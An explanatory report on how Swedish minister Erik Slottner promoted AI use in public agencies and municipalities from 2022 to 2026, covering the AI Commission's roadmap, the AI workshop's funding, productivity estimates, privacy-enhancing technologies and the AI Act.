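# Erik Slottner on using AI in Swedish public administration

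## Who is Erik Slottner, and where has he set out his views on AI?

Erik Slottner is a Swedish politician from the Christian Democrats, a centre-right party. From 18 October 2022 to 4 December 2026 he was Minister for Public Administration (*civilminister*) in the Ministry of Finance, responsible for digitalisation policy. In that role he publicly argued that government agencies, municipalities and regions should use AI more.

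His background is in city politics rather than technology. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *CV Erik Slottner* (2023), he studied political science at Linköping University from 2001 to 2003, led the Christian Democrats' group in the City of Stockholm from 2014, and was the city's vice mayor for elderly care and public safety from 2018 until he joined the government. He sat in the national parliament, the Riksdag, only from February to September 2018, as a substitute member, according to Riksdagen's *Erik Slottner (ChrDem)*. Before joining the ministry, he had been politically responsible for the kind of local service in which he later wanted more AI.

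Slottner's title varies between sources, though all refer to the same post. The government translates it as Minister for Public Administration, companies and trade bodies often write Minister for Civil Affairs, and the slides for two press conferences in 2025 list him as *digitaliseringsminister* (minister for digitalisation). His portfolio covered municipalities and regions, public procurement, central government administration, digital policy and consumer affairs. He spent about half his time on digitalisation, according to *Digitalization, AI and the Future of Sweden*, the technology consultancy HiQ's summary of a podcast interview with him.

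### What he controlled and what he could only encourage

Swedish ministries are small, and agencies (*myndigheter*), such as the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, do most of the state's work. They carry out government policy but decide individual cases on their own. The constitution bars ministers and parliament from telling an agency how to rule on a particular person's tax or benefit. The government may give agencies general instructions, but only by formal collective decision, so a minister cannot issue them alone.

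That left Slottner with money, assignments, guidelines, inquiries and bills as tools. Each agency receives a yearly letter (*regleringsbrev*) in which the government sets its budget and tasks. In *Sveriges digitaliseringsstrategi 2025-2030*, Slottner (2025) listed AI assignments in those letters among the reforms of the parliamentary term. *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the action plan for the government's AI strategy from the Government Offices (Regeringskansliet), contains more examples. The government increased funding for Lantmäteriet, the mapping authority, to develop a national platform where municipalities and agencies can publish geographical data, some of which could be useful for AI. It also told the financial management authority to bring in expertise on digitalisation, including AI, when working out how to guide officials who write impact assessments.

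In December 2025 the government issued a much broader instruction, telling more than 100 agencies, universities and university colleges to report how they could become better at using AI. Malin Östh, a Left Party member of parliament, described the assignment in a written question to Slottner, Riksdagen's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor*, and objected that the state would provide no training to go with it. Each agency's management still largely decided whether to use AI in work such as handling sickness benefit.

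He had even less power over municipalities and regions. Sweden's 290 municipalities run most schools, social services and elderly care, and its 21 regions run most health care. Both have elected assemblies and levy their own income tax, and the constitution protects their self-government, so the state needs a law to impose a new duty on them. Without such a law, a minister can only offer grants, guidance and shared services, which they may decline. This matters for Slottner's case because the government expected much of AI's benefit to come in health and social care, where the employer was usually a body he could not instruct.

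The handling of the national AI roadmap illustrates the relationship well. The Ministry of Finance sent the roadmap out for comment, and the City of Gothenburg had from 4 March to 4 June 2025 to reply (Göteborgs Stad, 2025). The city's executive office was broadly positive, but its approval did not commit Gothenburg to anything.

### The policy he spoke for, 2023–2026

The AI Commission produced that roadmap. The government had announced the Commission some months before appointing it, and in the autumn of 2023 Josef Fransson of the Sweden Democrats asked Slottner when the decision would come and what the body would look like. The Riksdag has the written answer on file. The government appointed the Commission on 7 December 2023, with eleven members including the chair, Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of Ericsson.

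The AI Commission had until 1 July 2025 to propose ways of strengthening the development and use of AI in Sweden. It finished in November 2024 because it thought political decisions were urgently needed (AI Commission, 2024). By then it had held over 200 meetings with more than 150 organisations and other interested parties. Its roadmap has 75 proposals, on subjects ranging from electricity supply to venture capital. The main one for public administration is an AI workshop (*AI-verkstad*), a shared service in which public bodies develop AI tools together. The roadmap's conclusions, including the blunt one that Sweden is lagging behind, are the Commission's, though they are easy to attribute to Slottner because the report opens with a letter addressed to him.

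The government then addressed AI through separate measures. In March 2025 Slottner and his party leader Ebba Busch, then minister for energy and business, presented an assignment for the Swedish Agency for Economic and Regional Growth to examine how AI could help simplify regulation. TechSverige's *AI race in government?* (2025), a comment from the technology companies' trade association, treated it as one more sign that ministers were competing over AI. On 28 May Slottner presented the Digitalisation Strategy for 2025–2030. The spring budget had already included money for the AI workshop and for a larger regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a public body can test an AI idea in dialogue with IMY, the privacy authority, before using it.

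Three weeks later, on 18 June, Slottner set out the task of a new inquiry in *Integritetsbevarande metoder*. It would look into privacy-enhancing technologies, such as synthetic data, which let public bodies use data while exposing less about individuals. The trade association TechSverige welcomed the inquiry but was losing patience. After the consultation on the roadmap ended, TechSverige's *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses* (2025) called on ministers "to move from words to action". In September, its *Under construction* (2025) was milder, granting that an AI policy was taking shape but adding that the work could go faster.

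On 6 October 2025, Slottner received another inquiry's proposals for adapting Swedish law to the EU's AI Act. In a written answer to parliament on 26 November, Slottner (2025) promised an AI strategy during 2026. The government published it the following February, fifteen months after the Commission's roadmap, with a foreword by Prime Minister Kristersson and Slottner. The Commission had finished more than half a year early to get the politicians to act sooner, but the strategy still arrived about seven months after the Commission's original deadline. Some individual measures came earlier, as the spring budget shows.

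Slottner was still spending a good part of his time on digitalisation in the summer before the September 2026 election. It was on the agenda for his tour of Kalmar county on 15–17 August, according to Regeringskansliet's *Civilminister Erik Slottner besöker Kalmar, Nybro och Västervik* (2026). Just over a week before the election, he discussed AI in the public sector with the head of the trade association TechSverige in its *Erik Slottner on the Techsäkra Sverige podcast* (2026).

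### The change of government

Slottner spent his last eleven weeks in office as a caretaker minister. On 17 September Kristersson asked to resign, and the speaker of parliament formally dismissed him and all his ministers, who stayed on until a new government could take over (Regeringskansliet, *Statsministern leder en övergångsregering*, 2026). Parliament approved Kristersson for a second term on 30 November (Regeringskansliet, *Information och schema för regeringsskiftet den 4 december*, 2026). The new cabinet, in which the Centre Party joined the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals, took office on 4 December.

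Slottner is not in the new government. Responsibility for AI went to Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist of the Centre Party, the new business minister and deputy prime minister. Cavling (2026), in *Nya näringsministern*, an analysis in the business paper Realtid, reports that she has special responsibility for AI and space and regards AI as the government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions. In the 2023/24 session, when her party was in opposition, she put a written question to Slottner on international cooperation to regulate AI, which Riksdagen lists together with his reply.

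It is less clear who took over public administration. Regeringskansliet's (2026) list of ministers from the day of the change shows two at the Ministry of Finance, Elisabeth Svantesson for finance and Niklas Wykman for financial markets. Nobody has the title *civilminister* in that list or in the full list of 24 posts in *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026), from the rural magazine *Land*. Wykman was previously responsible for financial markets, property and gambling, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *CV Niklas Wykman*. Cavling also lists state-owned companies among his new duties but does not mention agencies or municipalities.

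The area probably stays where it was, at Finansdepartementet, the Ministry of Finance. The ministry has long described its remit as including municipalities and regions, digitalisation and the running of the state's own activities. If that still holds, the work falls to Svantesson or Wykman. But this is an inference from the old division of labour, which the new government may have changed. It is also unclear whether Thand Ringqvist's responsibility for AI covers its use inside agencies, or whether that part stays with whoever oversees them. No new role for Slottner was known as of 5 December.

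### Where his views are on record

Erik Slottner spoke about AI for four years as a minister but left little extended writing on it under his name alone. A search of the government's website and the Swedish press in December 2026 found no accessible op-ed signed by him on AI and no full text of a speech on it. Such articles may well exist, since Swedish ministers often write for the opinion pages and newspapers keep much of that behind paywalls, but this report cannot list them or attribute views to them. *Content from Erik Slottner*, the Government Offices of Sweden's English-language index of his output, has eight items, of which only one, a press release, concerns AI.

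In that release, the Government Offices of Sweden's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*, Slottner says that "we must take the lead in the development and use of AI". The quotation is attributed to him and he presumably approved it, so it is safe to take the general direction as his own. But it is press-office prose, and he also says that he looks forward to reading the proposals, so it is not evidence that he supports any of the 75.

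The closest thing to a speech is a greeting Slottner gave at the opening of an AI centre at Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm. Karolinska Institutet's *A message from Erik Slottner* quotes part of it, in which he calls the opening "an important piece of the puzzle for Sweden's growth as an AI nation". Ministers say such things at inaugurations, so the praise is weak evidence of how he judged Swedish AI elsewhere.

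The slides from Slottner's press conferences reliably show what he announced and when, but they give almost none of his reasons, since they consist of headings with a few words under each. They also need to be attributed with care. *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* (Slottner, 2025), the deck from October 2025, has his name on the front, but only the first few slides are his. The rest, including a proposal that supervisors should be able to fine public agencies for breaking the AI Act, come from the inquiry that was handing over its report.

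Slottner's spoken remarks on these occasions survive mostly in other people's quotations. The best-known so far appears in Östh's question, which quotes him as saying, when he presented the December 2025 assignment, that "we will see some mistakes and errors here and there" (translated from Swedish). He seems to be speaking freely, which makes the remark more revealing than a press release. But it entered the parliamentary record through an opponent who picked one sentence to make a point, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of more than that sentence says.

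The written answers to parliament are more reliable sources. Each is dated and signed by Slottner, the wording is exact, and members can hold him to it later. But officials normally prepare these answers, which state the government's position. In *Svar på fråga 2025/26:522 av Malin Östh (V)*, his reply of 25 February, Slottner (2026) wrote that "the government", rather than he himself, had great confidence in the agencies (again in translation). The answers can still show where ministers differed from their advisers. In the November 2025 answer, Slottner explained that the government was prepared to go further than the AI Commission on privacy-enhancing technologies. The Commission had mainly wanted research and guidance, while the government had set up an inquiry to prepare for using the technologies, with shared services and draft legislation.

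The foreword to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges AI-strategi* is the most considered statement Slottner has signed, and it includes the ambition that Sweden should be the best in the world at using AI in public administration. Kristersson signed it too, so it is good evidence of a position Slottner was willing to defend, but little evidence of which of them cared more about which parts. The strategy itself is a government document, and its details are not his personal opinions.

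Slottner's interviews exist chiefly as podcasts. They should be the best source for his views, because a host can press for reasons and he has to answer in his own words, but the written versions are summaries by the hosts, who have their own interests. One host, HiQ, is a consultancy that sells digital services, and the other is a lobby for technology companies. According to HiQ's summary, he doubts that digitalisation and AI would top the opinion polls as election issues, which is plausible and specific but still a paraphrase. Accounts of his visits are even less direct. *AI for societal benefit* (2025), from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, reports that his April 2025 visit to the centre's Linköping office dealt with solving crimes and processing cases faster. The person it quotes on how well the meeting went works for AI Sweden.

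## Why did he want agencies and municipalities to use more AI?

Slottner mainly wanted AI to free up staff time. He made this case most clearly in September 2025, in *Sweden leading the way in artificial intelligence*, an article on the Swedish government's English website. He said AI could help municipalities and regions "that have declining populations" by cutting the time employees spend on administration, so that "workloads can be lightened and more time can go towards core activities".

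He did not explain why a declining population is a problem. When people of working age move away, a municipality loses taxpayers and possible employees, but it still has to run schools and elderly care. If it cannot hire more social workers, it can try to get more hours of social work from those it has.

Digg, Sweden's Agency for Digital Government, made much the same case years earlier, before Slottner took office, in *Främja den offentliga förvaltningens förmåga att använda AI*, a report on public bodies' ability to use AI. The report cited an estimate from SKR, the association of municipalities and regions, that welfare services would have to recruit 500,000 people by 2026, and concluded that these workers did not exist.

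The case for AI combines three claims, that it lowers costs, improves service to citizens, and relieves staff shortages. Each may be true of some tool, but the same saved hours can't be used for all three. If a social worker saves five hours a week on documentation, her employer can cut five hours of pay, have her meet more clients, or use her to cover for a colleague it failed to recruit. In its article, the government promises taxpayers more for their money, but Slottner's own statement was that the saved hours should go to core activities, so he was arguing for service and staffing more than for savings.

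The examples published with his statement only partly fit his argument. After an outbreak of African swine fever in Västmanland, AI image recognition helped monitor wild boar in the infected zone, and Sweden got rid of the disease "in record time". The Swedish Forest Agency used similar technology on aerial and satellite data to find spruces infested with bark beetles. Both uses are sensible, since software can go through far more images than people can. But the government did not quantify AI's contribution in either case, and neither tool reduces paperwork.

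The closest match is Nacka, where the municipality was testing transcription tools so that social workers would spend less time writing up meetings. But Nacka is a prosperous, growing suburb of Stockholm, not the kind of place Slottner said he was worried about. Other examples concern cost or service. The Unemployment Insurance Inspectorate built a model to find incorrect benefit payments, and the Pensions Agency and the Tax Agency have chatbots for routine questions. The article also mentions case processing at the Public Employment Service. IMY began to review the agency's AI assessments of some job seekers in November 2026, according to *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026).

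### Instructions to agencies

Slottner's most direct means of getting agencies to use more AI was the reporting instruction they received in December 2025. According to Regeringskansliet, its purpose was to make the administration as a whole better at working with data and AI, and so improve the quality of its work. *Återrapportering av uppdrag om datadrivet arbete och AI* (2026), by MTM, the agency for accessible media, gives the instruction's heading as "increase the ability to use AI and new technology through data-driven work" (translated). MTM had to report how far it worked with data and what it was doing in that area.

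An agency could therefore comply by explaining that it used very little AI. TechSverige was still delighted, and in *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* it hoped that better-prepared agencies would find it easier to hire its member companies.

The replies describe a cautious start. Digg's *Redovisning av myndighetens användning av AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) reports that the agency used AI mainly to support knowledge-intensive work. Statistics Sweden (SCB) said it was still in a development phase, held back by old and fragmented systems, among other things. The Social Insurance Agency, which had answered a similar assignment a year earlier, wrote that it wanted to do much more but needed money, skills and changes in the law (Försäkringskassan, 2025), none of which a duty to report provides.

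### The AI workshop

The AI workshop was supposed to deal with some of those obstacles. Slottner signed the decision to investigate it on 10 July 2025. According to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (2025), if every agency and municipality has to find, test and scale up AI tools alone, they will repeat one another's work, and those with few specialists will fall behind. Jonatan Permert, who leads a project at AI Sweden to build a shared assistant, similarly said that 600 public organisations cannot each build their own AI tools.

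The government asked the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency to investigate the conditions for an AI workshop because they had already invested heavily in large-scale computing. They responded in January with *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket, 2026). A small municipality would be able to take a finished, quality-checked service from the workshop. Mörbylånga tried this in a pilot, using a tool from the Social Insurance Agency that masks personal data. A body with its own developers could instead experiment in a laboratory environment, develop its tool further in a second and run it in a third. Both kinds of user could get advice on law, security and procurement.

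Under the plan, up to ten bodies would use between one and five finished services in 2026, another 20 to 40 would join in 2027, and 40 to 50 more in 2028. That makes at most 100 by the end of 2028, about a sixth of Permert's 600. The environment for running home-made tools would not be fully established until 2029. The two agencies called the timetable a hypothesis, mainly because of unsettled legal questions. When they delivered the plan, they were still waiting for the formal assignment to build anything, according to Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden*. The workshop could therefore do little for shrinking municipalities while Slottner was minister.

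### What the government was prepared to pay

Slottner put the government's spending on AI and data at 479 million Swedish kronor (SEK) for 2026 and about SEK 500 million a year for 2027–2030, or roughly SEK 2.5 billion over five years, in his written answer of 26 November 2025, Finansdepartementet's *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Remiss från Finansdepartementet* (2025), the AI Commission had estimated that the workshop alone would cost SEK 2,145 million over five years and said that users should pay fees after that.

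The package had to pay for the workshop, a share of the AI computing centre at Linköping University, IMY's regulatory sandbox, better data sharing between public bodies and Sweden's contribution to an EU digital programme. The workshop got SEK 100 million a year for each of the two agencies, while the version the Commission imagined would have taken nearly the whole package.

| Five-year amount | SEK million | Source |
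|---|---|---|
| All AI and data measures, 2026–2030 | about 2,480 | Finansdepartementet |
| AI workshop, the Commission's estimate | 2,145 | Göteborgs Stad |
| AI workshop, the two agencies' estimate, 2026–2030 | 1,463 | Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket |
| AI workshop, planned funding, 2026–2030 | 1,000 | Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket |

The planned funding is less than half of what the Commission wanted and SEK 463 million short of the agencies' own, cheaper plan. It covers the first year's costs, but a gap opens in 2027 and is widest in 2029, when the workshop would cost SEK 347 million and receive only 200 million. The agencies hoped to charge fees as early as possible. In its risk analysis, the Tax Agency gave the highest rating for both likelihood and harm to the risk that charging fees would prove impossible and the workshop would take resources from its other work.

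### How much work could AI save?

The most careful Swedish attempt to test the staffing claim is a simulation from Örebro University, partly funded by a government expert group on public economics. In *Artificial Intelligence for Public Use*, Lodefalk, Engberg and colleagues (2025) began with register data on the occupations of everyone employed in the Swedish public sector. They scored each occupation by how far AI can do what the job requires, then combined the scores with official forecasts of demand for staff to calculate productivity year by year to 2044.

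In the baseline, with no further use of AI, productivity rises by 4 percent over the twenty years and the need for staff by 15 percent. The main scenario assumes that generative AI makes the most exposed occupations 10 percent more productive within ten years and other AI adds up to 5 percent, with somewhat faster growth afterwards. Under these assumptions, productivity rises by 15 percent and the need for staff by only 4 percent. In a more optimistic scenario that adds AI-controlled robots, the need for staff falls by 6 percent.

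These results support Slottner's call for more AI use, but they do not measure what AI does in an office. The researchers chose the productivity gain for the most exposed jobs and used register data to determine how that gain spread across the public sector. They assumed that every gain would save a corresponding amount of labour. They call the results indications, not forecasts. The inputs may also be too low, because the conservative scenario assumes no progress in AI research after 2023, which has already proved wrong.

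The distribution of the gains fits his argument less well, because central government gains most in every scenario with more AI. Regions and municipalities gain less because more of their employees do physical and personal work. The need for assistant nurses rises by 20 percent in the baseline scenario, and even with robots their productivity grows by only 11 percent by 2044. Lodefalk and colleagues also warn that AI could widen the gap between municipalities, since those already struggling may be unable to use it. AI would then help least in the places Slottner mentioned first, unless something like the workshop reached them.

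### SEK 140 billion and SEK 50 million

A far larger estimate that has circulated in Sweden, from the Digg report mentioned above, is that AI could be worth SEK 140 billion a year in the public sector. Digg consulted some of its sources as late as December 2019, and Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence to the front in Sweden’s National Technology Strategy* dates the report to 2020, so the estimate predates ChatGPT by about three years.

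Digg produced the estimate with the consultancy McKinsey. They started from about 400 existing uses of AI, judged about 100 relevant to Swedish public bodies and managed to put a value on 65. They calculated what those 65 would be worth if every relevant body used them in full. The total was about SEK 140 billion, or 6 percent of public spending at the time. About 106 billion would go to public bodies and the rest to companies, employees and others.

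Part of this value has little to do with staff time and comes from stopping incorrect benefit payments and collecting unpaid tax. Administrative support, which is closest to what Slottner talked about, accounts for about SEK 31 billion.

Digg said the figure was a gross value, not a forecast. It acknowledged that the figure does not deduct the cost of buying systems, retraining staff or running old and new systems side by side. The figure also does not account for the possibility that full adoption is too difficult. But it leaves out all later technology, so the true potential could be higher.

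Others repeated the number without those reservations. Göteborgs Stad's summary of the AI Commission's roadmap presents it as annual public-sector savings of up to SEK 140 billion, although Digg had assigned a quarter of the value outside the public sector. The sum in kronor is unchanged but now equals about 5 percent of public spending, presumably because spending has grown. Nobody seems to have redone the calculation for newer AI.

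Svea is a shared digital assistant that AI Sweden is developing with public bodies. When Slottner visited in April 2025, Svea had 6,000 registered users, and 85 percent of them reported time savings, better quality and greater job satisfaction, according to AI Sweden. A year later, more than 120 organisations were involved, and AI Sweden's *National and European AI Capability on the agenda as EU minister visits* (2026) valued the time saved at SEK 50 million a year, without giving a method for the calculation.

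Svea's figure is less than a two-thousandth of Digg's, but that ratio does not show how much of the potential Sweden has realised, because the two figures measure different things. Digg added up the value of 65 uses of AI across the whole public sector, assuming full adoption, and included tax revenue and gains to private companies. AI Sweden estimated the monetary value of the working time saved by one prototype, so its figure cannot be used to refute Digg's or scaled up to confirm it.

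The reported saving of SEK 50 million equals about 43 full-time posts at the workshop report's annual cost of SEK 1.16 million per employee, or somewhat more at ordinary municipal wages. Spread over 120 organisations, that is about a third of a post each. This is a respectable result for a pilot if the figure is right, but AI Sweden promotes the project, and the only published basis for the savings is users' own reports. In AI Sweden's *The organizations participating in Svea demonstrate the bold leadership that Sweden needs* (2025), Permert said that 2026 would bring the decisive step towards a permanent national service, but in May 2026 AI Sweden still called Svea a prototype.

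### Does saved time become better service?

Even a correct figure for time saved would not show whether the hours go to clients and patients, the last step in Slottner's argument. Somebody has to decide to use the hours that way and then protect them from other demands. Digg recognised the difficulty in its report, where it called expensive IT projects without the expected benefit a real problem and wrote that public bodies needed to get better at following up results.

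Organisations interviewed by the people planning the workshop said that adding AI to one step of a badly functioning process, with data locked in old systems, would not be enough. Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket concluded that large gains come late, after employers have changed how they work and trained their staff. They cited a survey in which only seven of Sweden's 30 largest agencies said they had offered employees training in how AI can be used. The shared tools Slottner promoted could make AI cheaper to obtain, but each employer would still have to pay for the reorganisation.

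Swedish companies, which are a rough comparison for public bodies, use AI more than companies in almost any other EU country. The effect on their productivity is still too small to measure, according to Gullström (2026), in *Forskaren*, an article in the business publication Dagens PS. Public bodies may do better or worse, but there is little research on this. People in the field say the costs and benefits of digitalisation are among the areas where knowledge is lacking, according to the foreword to a research overview by Sundberg, Gidlund and Nilsson (2025), published by the Swedish Research Council.

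AI can also save time while making the service worse. According to a critical essay in the left-wing newspaper Flamman, automated decisions tend to replace the conversation between an applicant and a case officer. The agency handles more cases per hour, but the applicant has less chance to explain her situation. A tool that writes up a social worker's notes after a meeting does not have this problem, because the meeting still takes place. Slottner's argument is stronger for such tools than for those that handle the case itself, but his September statement did not distinguish between them.

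### Should the state supply AI, and is AI needed?

TechSverige supported more AI in government but argued that the state should be a good customer and not a supplier. Its *Long-term strong digitization and AI development*, which summarises an opinion piece in the news outlet Altinget, welcomed a workshop that helped public bodies with law, procurement and coordination. But it warned that if the state developed and delivered its own digital services, it could crowd out the companies that do this for a living. The signatories had an obvious interest, since they included executives from Capgemini and Tunstall, but the workshop plan also lists a related risk that the workshop might build services nobody asks for.

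The two agencies said the workshop's role should depend on how much control a public body needs over its technology and data. A body with modest needs should normally buy on the market, with the workshop's help. The workshop would provide a state-run alternative where more control is needed, for instance because of secrecy or civil defence. The agencies argued that this division would keep them from competing with private firms.

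That answers much of the objection in principle, but a lot depends on who decides how much control is enough. In July 2026 the Government Offices, where Slottner worked, bought an AI platform from a private company, Intric. According to the company, the platform runs on Swedish infrastructure, does not depend on foreign cloud services and can be installed on the customer's premises (Intric, 2026). If the government's own offices can buy that much control, the category that only the state can serve may be fairly small. The law may also limit the workshop. The agencies found that if the workshop charged for its services, municipalities and regions would generally have to put them out to tender, which makes it harder to close the funding gap with fees.

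The researchers Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) raised a more basic objection in *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, less than two weeks after the roadmap was published. They criticised it for not first asking whether AI is needed at all. The government had already answered that question in the Commission's terms of reference, which were to strengthen the use of AI, so the criticism applies instead to the government, and to Slottner as the minister responsible.

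The workshop report comes closest to a reply. Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket, quoting the Agency for Public Management, wrote that public bodies must analyse whether AI can help them do their job better. One person they interviewed said that organisations want AI tools but do not know what for. This suggests that some of them had skipped the question too, and an instruction headed "increase the ability to use AI" was unlikely to prompt them to ask it. Asking it might lead to a different answer in Slottner's own example of time lost to administration. If social workers spend too long on documentation, the first thing to check is whether all of it is necessary. A transcription tool makes documentation quicker to produce, and may make it easier to keep requirements that nobody needs.

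## How did he answer concerns about trust, legal certainty and data protection?

Slottner gave his fullest answer to these concerns on 25 February 2026, in his reply to Malin Östh of the Left Party. She had asked how he would make sure that the agencies now instructed to use more AI, several of which handle very sensitive data, had the skills and conditions to do so effectively and with legal certainty (*rättssäkerhet*). In Sweden, this term means that public decisions must be lawful, predictable, consistent across similar cases and open to appeal.

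In her question, which Riksdagen has published, Östh granted that AI could make life simpler and more efficient, but she complained that the government only asked for more of it. She wanted concrete proposals for regulation and an analysis of what happens when the technology goes wrong. She also asked how more AI would affect working conditions at the agencies, since generative AI may hit women's jobs and pay hardest. She cited a union's view that digitalisation works best when staff have a say.

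### The answer to Östh

Slottner replied mainly by listing measures to support public bodies. He said the AI workshop would help them with legal and ethical questions, the government had strengthened IMY's regulatory sandbox, and Digg and IMY had written guidelines on generative AI. He added that the government had stressed ethics, security and non-discrimination in its AI assignments to agencies, and ended by saying the government had great confidence in them.

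The most concrete measure is the sandbox, in which IMY's experts advise public bodies on data protection and publish their conclusions for others to use. Kalmar municipality took part with a project on AI transcription in its social services. According to PAI Platform's *Sweden's IMY Issues Innovation-Sandbox Guidance on AI Transcription in Social Services* (2026), IMY concluded that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, allows such transcription as long as people review what the AI writes and the municipality takes certain technical and organisational precautions. Nacka was testing the same kind of tool, so one municipality's project can spare others much of the legal work. But the sandbox covers only specific projects and only their data protection issues.

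The guidelines, which Digg and IMY delivered in January 2025, cover every public body but are not binding. The two agencies recommend generative AI where it gives faster and better results than people can, but "with great awareness of the applicable regulations, risks and responsibilities involved", according to their summary, quoted in TechSverige's *New year, new opportunities for AI* (2025). This advice mainly helps officials who already know the regulations. TechSverige welcomed the guidelines but suspected that other kinds of AI would raise more questions, and the Social Insurance Agency's experience, described below, suggests that it was right.

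Slottner answered the part of Östh's question about conditions fairly well, since an agency with a legal problem would have somewhere to get help. His answer on skills was weaker, because he described what the workshop would do once it existed but did not respond to her point that the state would not pay for any training.

Slottner did not mention two measures that were relevant to what Östh asked, though neither amounts to training for the hundred agencies. According to Regeringskansliet's action plan, the state had paid seven universities and colleges to develop short AI courses for people already in work. The Gender Equality Agency was also to examine how agencies that use AI to support decisions apply its method for preventing unequal treatment of women and men. Slottner also did not address Östh's points about impact analyses and staff influence.

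His remaining answer was that he had confidence in the agencies. A Swedish minister can hardly say anything else in public, because he may not interfere in their individual decisions. But Östh had asked how he would ensure an outcome, and confidence alone doesn't do that. There was also reason to doubt that the agencies were ready. Digg surveyed them and judged that, with a few exceptions, they were generally not very mature in their handling of data. Only a third had systematic ways of using what they learned from their data. The union Akavia wanted every agency to draw up a plan explaining how it uses AI, or why it does not, and to have enough money to develop the technology without neglecting its core work.

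### Sharing data without exposing people

Public bodies need data to build and test AI tools, and much of the data they hold is about identifiable people. In its summary of a conversation with Slottner, HiQ describes balancing sharing data for innovation with protecting it from intrusion as a central political challenge.

Slottner's answer to concerns about data protection was largely technical. When he presented the inquiry into privacy-enhancing technologies (PET) in June 2025, his slides described them as methods that "wash" data of sensitive details (translated). He gave anonymisation, pseudonymisation and synthetic data as examples. The inquiry was to examine when public bodies can use such methods, and it could propose shared services, changes in the law and an advisory function.

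Describing pseudonymisation as a "wash" overstates how well it hides people's identities. A municipality might want a company to build a tool that predicts which elderly people are likely to fall. Before handing over its home-care records, it replaces every name and personal identity number with a code and locks away the key that connects codes to people. If the file leaks, a stranger cannot look up a woman by name. But the file may still describe someone born in 1931 who lives in a certain village, had hip surgery in March and takes medicine for depression. A neighbour who knows the first three facts can recognise her and learn the fourth. The municipality can also use the key to identify her, so for the municipality the records are still personal data under the GDPR.

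Anonymisation goes further by removing or blurring details until nobody can identify her, though this may also remove what the company needs to predict falls. With synthetic data, the municipality would share invented records that follow the same patterns as the real ones. This is safer, but an unusual person can still be identified if the invented records are too close to the originals.

These methods protect people's data during a tool's development or testing, but they do much less to protect the people an agency later uses it on. A model trained on coded records can be as unfair to women as one trained on records with names, and an agency that wants to investigate or help a particular person has to know who that person is. PET therefore addresses much of the concern about data protection but hardly any of the concern about legal certainty.

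In January 2026 the government also asked Digg to propose how companies, researchers and other agencies could work with public data in secure environments without moving it to their own systems. Slottner signed the decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning att föreslå en samverkansstruktur* (2026). The body that holds the data would decide which users to let in and which AI models to trust. In the example above, the company would use the home-care file without taking it away, but someone would still have to check anything the company did take, including the trained model.

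The assignment became known for the phrase "the gold of our time". *Mining Modern Gold*, an article on Hyperight, a trade site for data and AI, quotes it as the government's description of data. The phrase is not in the decision Slottner signed, where the plainer wording is that public data should be a broad resource that creates value for society. It is therefore better evidence of how the government advertised the assignment than of how Slottner thought about data.

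Hyperight's claim that Sweden was finally dismantling its "data silos" was premature, because Digg had only been asked to write a proposal. It got at most SEK 3 million and about four months for the work, and delivered *Förslag på samverkansstruktur och tjänster för data och AI* (2026) on 29 May. Parliament then went further. According to SCB, it passed a law on 11 June with requirements meant to make public bodies' data work across systems.

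Secure environments also do not settle who supplies the technology. In the University of Gothenburg's *Three voices on*, David Suh, a legal adviser at IMY, warns that public bodies may become dependent on certain suppliers, which matters most for personal data when the supplier is based outside the EU. The government's action plan promised a cloud services policy that would take security into account, but Slottner did not raise the matter with Östh.

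### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the regulation Östh wanted. eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2024), a report from a cooperation programme for Swedish agencies, describes it as partly a product law and partly a rights law. The Act bans some uses of AI and allows others on conditions such as registration and supervision. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, public bodies that use AI to decide who gets essential benefits or services face strict rules on technology, transparency and governance, and must assess the risks to human rights before they start.

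Agencies that piloted the rules found them manageable. In eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), they report that much of the work is keeping their AI systems in order and documenting them, which will mean more administration. That is slightly awkward for a minister who promoted AI as a way to reduce administration, but the extra work seems reasonable when a system affects whether people get their benefits.

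The inquiry that reported to Slottner in October 2025 proposed giving the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) the main responsibility for enforcing the AI Act in Sweden, according to its slides from his press conference. PTS would also supervise AI used to assess benefits, while IMY would cover areas such as policing and migration. The EU lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and the inquiry proposed allowing fines, with a cap and an exemption for the courts' judicial work. It also proposed a sandbox for the AI Act under PTS, separate from the one IMY already had for data protection.

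These proposals would have been Slottner's best reply to Östh, because they would give somebody the power to intervene when an agency misjudges. The consultation on them closed on 23 February 2026, two days before he answered her. He mentioned neither the inquiry nor the AI Act, perhaps because the government had not yet taken a position.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies make decisions without any official taking part, but it does not distinguish between systems that follow fixed rules and generative AI. IMY's director general described this gap in a speech seven weeks after Slottner's answer (Leijonram, 2026, *Anförande av Eric Leijonram*). According to the speech, automated decisions had worked well because the older systems followed fixed rules, so an applicant who met criteria A and B always got outcome C. Generative AI calculates probabilities instead, which makes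 it harder to guarantee that decisions are predictable and that agencies treat equal cases equally.

Under the GDPR, a country that permits fully automated decisions with legal effects must also provide safeguards. Swedish law gives people a right to reasons and ways to appeal, but no right to specific information about how an automated decision was made, or to have a human review it if they object. Leijonram noted that the government had so far considered the existing law sufficient. Ministers may not decide cases for an agency, but the government can propose better rules for how agencies decide them, which weakens the constitutional excuse for Slottner's answer.

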